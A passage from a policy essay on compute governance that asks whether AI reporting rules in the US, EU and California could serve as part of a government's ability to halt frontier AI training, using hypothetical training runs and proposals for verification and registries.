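Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it might have around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A long halt would therefore need evidence from both countries that it was holding.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four checks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared models were trained as their developers say, and that those models have the properties the rules require. They also have to account for all the work in known data centres and make sure that nobody has a hidden one. A cheat will try to evade whichever check is weakest. For example, if inspectors had a 95% chance of catching misuse in a known data centre but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden one, the cheat would build a hidden one.

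There are six kinds of evidence, or layers, that could support these checks:

- security features inside the chips, which could record what the chips do
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

A full version of any one layer could in principle verify compliance by itself. In practice, governments could almost immediately use the three layers that rely on people, but evaders could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues limit their study to work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and leave open what happens after inspectors catch a violator.

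A complete shutdown would be easier to verify than a partial one. Barnett describes a last resort in which states disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the hardware has no power. Inspectors would not have to distinguish training from ordinary use, though they would still have to search for hidden sites. But a complete shutdown would also end the country's AI services, so its government would probably prefer a partial one, even though it is harder to verify.

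*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is fairly optimistic that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, although verifying some would need major investment. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design that could be added to existing data centres, but it is still a working draft, and its author invites experts to point out mistakes.

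States have accepted intrusive checks before. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other monitor nuclear sites under the START treaties. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which cannot refuse (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*), though no member has ever done so.

The United States and China have not agreed on any verifiable limit on training. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026) and to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of what they now call "super intelligence" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving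 AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate.

### What Chinese developers have to file

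American officials might hope to learn something from China's filing system. By 31 October 2026, developers had filed 1,245 generative AI services with the national regulator, and local offices had registered another 955 applications that use a model filed by someone else. These figures come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), which also states that the procedure is for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people.

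The filing duty applies when a developer releases a service to the public. Article 2 of the rules exempts companies and research institutions that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China (Sidley's English text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). A Chinese developer could therefore train a model of any size and use it in-house, or sell it only abroad, without filing. Some Chinese rules do affect training. For example, The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* lists the governance of training data among the duties in the country's rules on synthetic media. But a developer can manage its data properly without telling the regulator that it is about to begin a large training run.

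A separate set of measures, which ten Chinese institutions issued in April 2026, does apply during development. According to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, companies, universities and research institutes must set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they go ahead. Experts must also review certain high-risk projects. Each organisation has its own committee but may also send reviews to outside service centres. The committees' files would probably help the Chinese government find a project it wanted to stop, but would do little to reassure the US government, which cannot read them.

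### Three runs under the four rules

The American reporting order and the cloud proposal are not in force, but it is useful to see what a government would have if they were. The table assumes that all four rules apply, in the form of the Commerce Department's 2024 proposals where the text was not final. It follows three imaginary projects:

- **Declared run:** an American company uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP in its own data centres to train a model for sale worldwide.
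- **In-house model:** an American company uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model that it never sells, and its San Francisco staff use the model to automate AI research.
- **Rented run:** a Chinese-owned company that has told no government about its plans uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, moving between two American clouds and two Malaysian ones.

| What officials would learn | Declared run | In-house model | Rented run |
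|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The compute estimate, within two weeks of the company making it | Probably nothing, since the model stays off the EU market | Nothing, even if the company plans to sell in the EU, because it hides the run |
| US order and reporting rule | The planned run and the clusters, in a quarterly notice | The planned run; later use only if officials ask | That the American clusters exist, if they are large enough, but not who rents them |
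| California SB 53 | Nothing new until staff use the model or the company releases it | A summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, usually every three months | Nothing |
| US cloud proposal | Nothing, because the company is American and uses its own machines | Nothing, because the company is American | A report from an American provider that knows about the training; otherwise the customer's details stay with the provider |

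#### The declared run

Suppose the company plans the run in March and starts it on 1 August with 200,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, the run takes 72 days and ends on 12 October. The April notice would give American officials three and a half months to ask questions, including where the run will take place.

None of the four rules would let them forbid it. American officials could demand more information, and California could do nothing until a later duty applied. The Commission could try to use its power over systemic risks, though there are doubts about whether that power covers training, and it could not send anyone into a building in Texas. The order to stop would have to be made under the new American law imagined above.

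If the company obeyed, its own engineers would end the job. If it refused, officials could have the electricity company disconnect the site, although a site with its own generators might keep running until someone went in and shut it down. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the cluster would draw about 280 megawatts. The electricity company's meters would show within minutes that this load had disappeared, and inspectors could confirm the shutdown at the site.

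It would be harder to show that the run had not resumed elsewhere. The cluster reports would give officials a list of the company's other large sites, where they could station inspectors. Chinese analysts would know much less. Satellite images might suggest that activity at one site had fallen, but the company's other data centres would still be busy serving customers, so the analysts could not tell whether one of them had taken over the run. The United States would have to let foreign inspectors in or find some other way to share the evidence.

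The date of the order would also matter. If the run stopped on 1 September, after 31 days, the company would already have used 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, about twice California's threshold for a frontier model. Officials would then have to guard weights that might be dangerous even without further training.

#### The in-house model

A power to end training runs would be little use against this model once its training was over, because the danger comes from the research it does afterwards. Much of that research may need few chips. Scher cites an analysis of the technical innovations behind two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of them took fewer than eight H100s, or around 10^21 FLOP in total, to develop. Eight H100s can do that much computation in under four days, and it is a hundred-thousandth of the American reporting threshold. The company would have to report a large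 run to train a successor, but not the thousands of small experiments that led to it.

Of the four rules, SB 53 would be the most likely to alert officials to the model's use, through the company's risk summaries. But a summary might arrive three months after the research began, and California could not order the company to stop. Commerce officials have broad power to question companies and could ask about the model's use, but only if they thought to do so. An effective halt would require the law to cover the use of a model as well as its training.

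Cutting the power would be a poor way to enforce such an order. The company probably runs the model on some of the same chips it uses to serve customers, so officials would interrupt its public services too. The company could instead block its staff's access to the model within minutes. But it would still have the weights, and a few researchers with a small cluster could keep using the model.

To confirm that the research had stopped, inspectors would have to check what the company's models were working on. Many AI companies already use automated classifiers to spot prohibited requests, and Scher thinks they could add AI research to the list without much difficulty. It would be far harder to prove to outsiders that the classifiers are applied to all of the models' work. Scher also suggests automated reviews of the company's code and full-time auditors in its offices. The Nuclear Regulatory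 Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

Employees may be the best source of information while people still do much of the research. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI, few enough to interview regularly, and guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort devoted to it to 1–10% of its former level. If models can do the research by themselves, an illegal project would need few people, so there would be few potential whistleblowers. The main difficulty would then be finding secret data centres, which Scher already considers the hardest part of the problem.

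#### The rented run

Renting computers abroad is already normal for Chinese developers. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) says that their frontier training still relies largely on advanced foreign chips, which they access through offshore partners. This company is unusual because it hides the run by dividing it among providers.

If a company spends 3 × 10^25 FLOP at each of four 100,000-chip clusters, it needs about nine days at each and 35 days in all. An American provider that learned of the training on the first day would have 15 days to report it. By then the company could have finished at that provider's cluster and moved its saved weights to the next cloud. The report would still be useful, because officials would learn that the run existed and have a name to send to other providers.

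Under the cloud proposal, the Secretary of Commerce could not close the accounts without evidence of hacking, so this order would also depend on some other power. Once the order had legal force, an American provider could carry it out by suspending the accounts. To enforce it in Malaysia, American officials would need help from the local government or the data centre's operator. Their only leverage under the November 2026 remote-access rule would be a threat to cut off the operator's future supply of chips.

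All four providers would have to act at about the same time. If one American cloud suspended the company's account on Monday and the Malaysian operator waited until Friday, the company could continue the run in Malaysia in the meantime.

Each provider could confirm that it had closed the company's account and show officials the records, but none could say whether the company had kept a copy of the weights or rented another cluster under a different name. To find out, American officials would have to question every provider with enough chips, and Chinese officials would have to question the company itself. Beijing would have little reason to question the company unless it had agreed to the halt.

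## Whether reporting rules count as part of an off switch

People who want governments to be able to halt AI development tend to welcome reporting rules, even weak ones. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. To halt AI development, a government has to know who is training what.
2. Reporting rules supply some of that knowledge.
3. A government with such rules can add the missing functions later, at less cost or delay than one that starts from nothing.
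4. Reporting rules are therefore a partial off switch.

The conclusion is hard to judge because "partial" can mean at least three things: a component of a working system, a weaker version of it, or a step toward it. In a building with no working sprinklers, a smoke detector designed to trigger them is a component. A bucket of water is a weaker version, since it puts out small fires today. A water main under the street is a step, since it puts out nothing itself but makes installing sprinklers cheaper and more likely. A reporting rule could be any of these, and evidence that it is one may not show that it is another.

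### Stopping without knowing who is training

How much officials need to know depends on how selective the halt is. To stop one dangerous training run and leave the rest of the industry alone, they have to know whose run it is. They could cut the power to every large data centre with only a list of buildings, and satellite images and building permits already provide much of one. But a blanket shutdown would also end services that more than a billion people use, so most governments would want a selective halt and would need to know whose run to stop.

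The US government has already acted against particular models without a reporting rule. In June 2026 it issued an export-control order against two Anthropic models, in the form of an "is-informed" letter according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order followed a tip from another company. According to Sexton's *Check Before Launch* (2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, that company had found a way around one model's safeguards and told officials who had not taken part in earlier safety evaluations.

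A tip was enough because everyone knew that the models existed and other companies could try them. Outsiders cannot try a model that is still in training. Tips also lead to erratic decisions. Sexton notes that the government had not found Anthropic's model to be riskier than others, and that it treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had similar capabilities, very differently.

### What companies could report before training

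At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to assess the risks of their models before and during training, and to share with governments what they could not publish. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, worked out what that might include:

- when the run will start and end
- how much compute it will use
- what is in the training data, such as biological sequences
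- how capable the company expects the model to be, and whether it will approach a risk threshold
- how the company will watch for surprises during training
- where the clusters are, who owns them, what powers them and how much computing power they have
- how the company protects its sites, staff and computers
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long

An Article 52 notice must include the compute estimate but none of the other items. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain in general terms how they protect unreleased weights, but it doesn't require them to report anything about a particular run before it starts. So reporting rules supply some of the knowledge needed for a halt, but the two in force supply little of what they could. Belfield points out that companies already have all this information, because they plan when, where and how to do such an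 expensive run before starting it.

A fuller report would also be easier to check. Belfield expects the length of the run, the compute, the size of the dataset and the predicted capabilities to be roughly in proportion, so officials could check them against each other. Suppose a company reports a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP on 100,000 chips from 1 March to 24 July. At 40% utilisation, the cluster from the earlier examples would finish that run in about two weeks, a tenth of the 145 days reported. Either the compute estimate is wrong or the chips will spend most of their time on something else. Officials could not spot this mismatch from the compute figure alone.

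Belfield expected the location of a training run to become harder to keep secret anyway, because a one-gigawatt cluster would make economic sense only for frontier training. That reason looks doubtful now that OpenAI uses about half of its computing power to serve users.

### A registry that customers enforce

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed a reporting rule that was meant to work as an off switch from the start. Developers of models near or above GPT-4's level would register them with a secure government office. They would confidentially disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would keep the weights. It would be illegal for anyone to deploy an unregistered model or use its services.

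Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, explained the purpose of registration in a late 2023 talk, *Building an Off Switch for AI*. The office could refuse to register a model, or cancel its registration if someone discovered a danger. It would then be illegal for customers to use the model. Hadfield compared this to requiring employers to check work permits and banks to check their customers. Companies' own lawyers and compliance departments would enforce the rule, so the government would not have to send anyone. A developer that expected to lose its market would also have less reason to invest in the next model.

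The registry would be a weaker version of an off switch for products, because it would combine information, legal authority and a means of enforcement. If it had existed in June 2026, officials could have withdrawn Anthropic's models from the American market by cancelling their registration, without having to treat a safety problem as an export issue.

It would do much less to limit training. Under the fuller proposal in *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), developers report a model before releasing it to the public. They could train for months before that, and a company that kept its model in-house might never have to register it. The effect on investment would probably take years, and would be weakest for a company that wanted to use the model to speed up its own research.

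None of the four rules makes customers responsible in this way. The US cloud proposal comes closest because it would require cloud companies to check who their customers are, but it would not require them to check whether anyone had approved the model.

### Adding the missing functions later

Barnett argues that reporting rules are an inexpensive early step towards being able to halt AI development. Governments should at least require companies to report their models' capabilities, safety incidents and stocks of AI hardware, and should protect whistleblowers. Audits, resident inspectors and regular staff interviews could follow. These measures would not themselves halt development, but most would also help a government that only wanted to slow it or require certain safety techniques, so the effort would not be wasted if nobody ever ordered a halt.

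Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how the rules might expand. Developers would first have to give advance notice of a training run, then submit a risk assessment, and later get approval before starting, as with rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. Cluster reports would become usage reports and audits. Officials would halt runs that broke the rules, such as those started without notice. This power would not cover an alarming run that the developer had fully reported, unless approval was already required.

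The proposed FRONTIER Act would combine reporting and auditing duties with emergency orders that could suspend a model's development and internal use, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The bill tracker PolicyRisk reports that provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days, and that final orders would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed. Suspending one model for a year would therefore take a provisional order, a final order and three renewals. A ten-year halt would take about 40 renewals for each model, so the power suits emergencies better than a long moratorium.

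Judging by two earlier cases, having a reporting rule already in place could save anywhere from three months to several years. After President Biden's 2023 order, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took 88 days to send out its first survey, which is long enough for three 29-day runs. The cloud proposal took three years to go from a presidential order to a draft, and it is still not in force.

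But reporting costs less than the other parts of an off switch. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing OpenAI's plan for evaluating frontier models, found that most of what the system needs to function did not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it. The rest of the system would depend on, among other things, agreed thresholds and institutions able to assess models. A reporting law can set the thresholds, but it can't supply those institutions. Sexton puts the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models, at $15 million, a small fraction of the cost of one frontier model, and wants at least $100 million a year. Many of the tools for controlling chips remotely are not ready, regardless of budget.

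Some measures also become harder to add the longer a government waits. Barnett rates the ways governments could lose the option of restraint by how easily they could recover it. Weak enforcement, the political influence of AI companies and states' refusal to accept inspections are reversible. Losing track of existing hardware is difficult to reverse, and better training methods and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse.

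On these ratings, the claim that a government can add the rest of an off switch later is sounder for laws than for chips. In 2028, Congress could pass a power to halt development that it rejected in 2026, but officials could not easily trace chips that had changed hands several times in between. The duty to report large clusters would therefore have been the hardest part of the four rules to replace later. The United States gave up that duty when it revoked the 2023 order.

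Barnett also cautions that comprehensive monitoring of training may have little place in a system that relies mainly on legal liability or on companies' reports about their own safety frameworks. California's SB 53 relies largely on such reports. The state could spend years improving the law, with better risk summaries and faster incident reports, without getting closer to locating a training run.

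### Parts that work only together

Al Ramiah and colleagues compare their plan for a pause to a tripod whose legs are technical limits in the hardware, the tracing of chips and customers, and legal rules. They warn that the plan may collapse if any leg is missing, and they consider neither tracing nor legal force adequate without the other. On this view, a government with only reporting rules might be unable to stop anything.

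Some invented numbers show how far the objection goes. Suppose a stop succeeds only if officials detect the run, locate it, have authority over it and can enforce their order, and that these are independent. With good reporting rules but no authority, the chance of success might be

0.9 × 0.7 × 0 × 0.8 = 0

Better reporting cannot raise the chance of a successful halt while officials have no legal authority to order one. If Congress grants that authority, the chance rises to about 50%. Without the reporting rules, if officials had only a 30% chance of detecting the run, the same law would give them about a 17% chance. The rules would therefore triple the chance of success once the law passed.

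The tripod argument is therefore good evidence that a reporting rule is not a weaker version of an off switch, because a weaker version would still need a little of every function. A rule that only collects information does not stop runs, whereas the US-only off switch that Barnett and Scher suggest as a possible minimum could stop them inside the country, though it would cover less territory than a global one.

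The argument does not rule out a reporting rule as one component of an off switch, since a component is still a component when the others are missing. Al Ramiah and colleagues also give some support for treating early reporting as a step. They expect voluntary measures to fail eventually because companies and governments have too much to gain by defecting, but they think a register of chip production or customer checks could start voluntarily and prepare the way for binding rules.

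Officials who receive regular notices may think they have more control than they do, and put off the harder work. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a prominent supporter of transparency laws, wrote in June 2026 that safety advocates had backed such laws partly to "tee up a fast reaction in the future". He added, "These are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible."

### Honest reporting when a report can stop a run

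Companies have much less incentive to report honestly if a report could lead officials to stop a training run than if it only means more paperwork. No government is known to have used a report this way, so the objection rests on incentives rather than experience, but the incentives are strong.

Suppose a run is worth $2 billion to its developer, and an honest report adds ten percentage points to the chance that officials stop it. Reporting honestly then costs the developer an expected $200 million, while the maximum fine under the Defense Production Act is $10,000. The EU's maximum would be $1.2 billion for a company with sales of $40 billion. If the Commission always imposed the maximum, that company could expect to lose more by hiding the run than by reporting it only if its chance of getting caught was above one in six.

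A company could also avoid reporting without lying. It might plan a run just below the threshold, use the full 30% margin the Commission allows in compute estimates, or skip tests whose results it would not want to disclose. Skipping tests would leave everyone, including the company's own safety staff, less informed than before the rules existed.

The usual answer is to avoid relying on the developer alone. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that reports will give a regulator assurance if they become trustworthy and officials combine them with other checks, such as outside audits. Cloud companies could provide one such check. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) notes that a narrow focus on frontier AI would involve only a few developers and computing providers, so officials could reasonably compare their accounts. Belfield also mentions having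 an auditor send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run, and the auditor learns nothing else about the work.

False reports can also be useful if someone can check them. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe how the International Atomic Energy Agency found discrepancies in North Korea's nuclear declarations in the 1990s. The declarations gave inspectors specific claims to disprove. But North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it later tested nuclear weapons, so detecting the false reports did not stop the programme.

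Hadfield and colleagues reply instead that a simple duty to register separates companies that are willing to follow the rules from those that are not, so officials can look harder at the second group. This works while registering places little burden on a company. Once a report can end a project worth billions, even a company that usually follows the rules has a motive not to report, and officials can no longer identify the bad actors by their failure to register.

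Of the three meanings of "partial", this problem most undermines the idea of reporting as a component, because a component has to keep working once it is connected to the rest of the system. If developers withhold information because their reports could trigger a halt, it doesn't help that they reported fully before the halt mechanism existed. Reports from cluster owners and chip sellers would be more reliable because those companies have less to lose from a halt, though a cloud company that has invested in a developer may have nearly as much to lose as the developer.

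### Rules that one signature can revoke

In September 2024, Belfield described frontier AI regulation as government policy in the United States and expected the existing structures to create their own pressure to close loopholes. Four months later, President Trump revoked the order behind the American reporting scheme. Reporting rules that the next government can quickly revoke do not make a complete off switch much more likely.

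The order still had some lasting effect. Belfield noted that 10^26 FLOP had emerged as a standard threshold for closer scrutiny, and California wrote the same figure into SB 53 after the revocation. A future administration could also reuse the text of the BIS proposal instead of drafting a new one. This is some evidence that even a failed rule can be a step toward an off switch, although neither the threshold nor the old draft would help officials find a training run next month.

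Statutes are harder to remove, particularly if several legislatures pass similar ones. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reported in June 2026 that Illinois's legislature had passed a transparency bill like those of California and New York. Undoing all three at the state level would take three repeals, but Congress could override them with one law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the broader draft that led to the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it worse than nothing as written because it would displace so many state laws. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted state rules to stay unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's own proposals.

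Giving up state laws in exchange for a federal power to halt frontier AI development is worthwhile only if that power lasts. If a later Congress repealed the power but kept the ban on state rules, the country would be worse off than under a patchwork of state laws.

Orders to stop can be as short-lived as reporting rules. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that the Commerce Department ended its June directive against Anthropic on June 30, after 18 days. Sexton complains that the administration did not explain the decision or what had made the model safe. He wants a framework "durable enough to outlast any single administration".

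### The consent of those who reject a halt

Many people do not want governments to have an off switch. Some think the dangers of AI are speculative, some expect more harm from delaying AI than from developing it, and some fear what a government would do with the power. Calling a transparency law a partial off switch gives them a good reason to vote against it.

California's SB 53 seems likely to have won acceptance partly because it restricted so little. Governor Newsom signed it a year after vetoing SB 1047, which included a shutdown duty that SB 53 lacked. Other things had also changed, including the requirement for audits, so the comparison does not prove this. OpenAI's request for limits on how BIS could use companies' reports also suggests that reporting rules are easier to accept when they restrict less.

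Arguing that reporting is a step towards an off switch can make reporting rules harder to pass, because stronger evidence that they lead to stopping powers gives opponents more reason to block them. Hadfield and colleagues assured readers that registration need not bring any other substantive requirements "at this point", but in the same article called it a foundational step towards licensing. A developer that fears licensing will pay more attention to the second statement.

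Governments would also lose help that they cannot legally compel if reporting rules were treated as part of an off switch. Two Google DeepMind researchers worked with academics and policy researchers on *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues), which studies how developers should report safety-critical information. It is much less certain that a company would let its staff help design a tool for shutting down its own training runs.

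One reply is that companies already face stop orders and might prefer them to come from competent officials. Sexton says that a government veto over releases is "already the status quo". Just Security similarly warned after the June order that, without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department might be able to act only through private, one-off directives. Belfield thinks governments are more likely to overreact if they learn of powerful models only from a company's announcement. On this view, reporting early gives a developer some protection against a panicked ban.

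Some developers have also become more willing to accept limits, but companies still accept reporting far more readily than being stopped. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that the release of models that fail to meet high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). But Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* warned against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power", and the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block even a release.

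Legislators could try to protect that consent by leaving the reporting rules alone and putting the power to order a halt in a separate law, with its own test and safeguards. They would then have to decide whether officials could use the reports as grounds for such an order. Banning that use would give companies less to fear, but the reports would no longer work as part of an off switch. Without a ban, companies would again have a reason to hide their runs, and officials would depend more on cluster owners, chip sellers and employees to find out about them.
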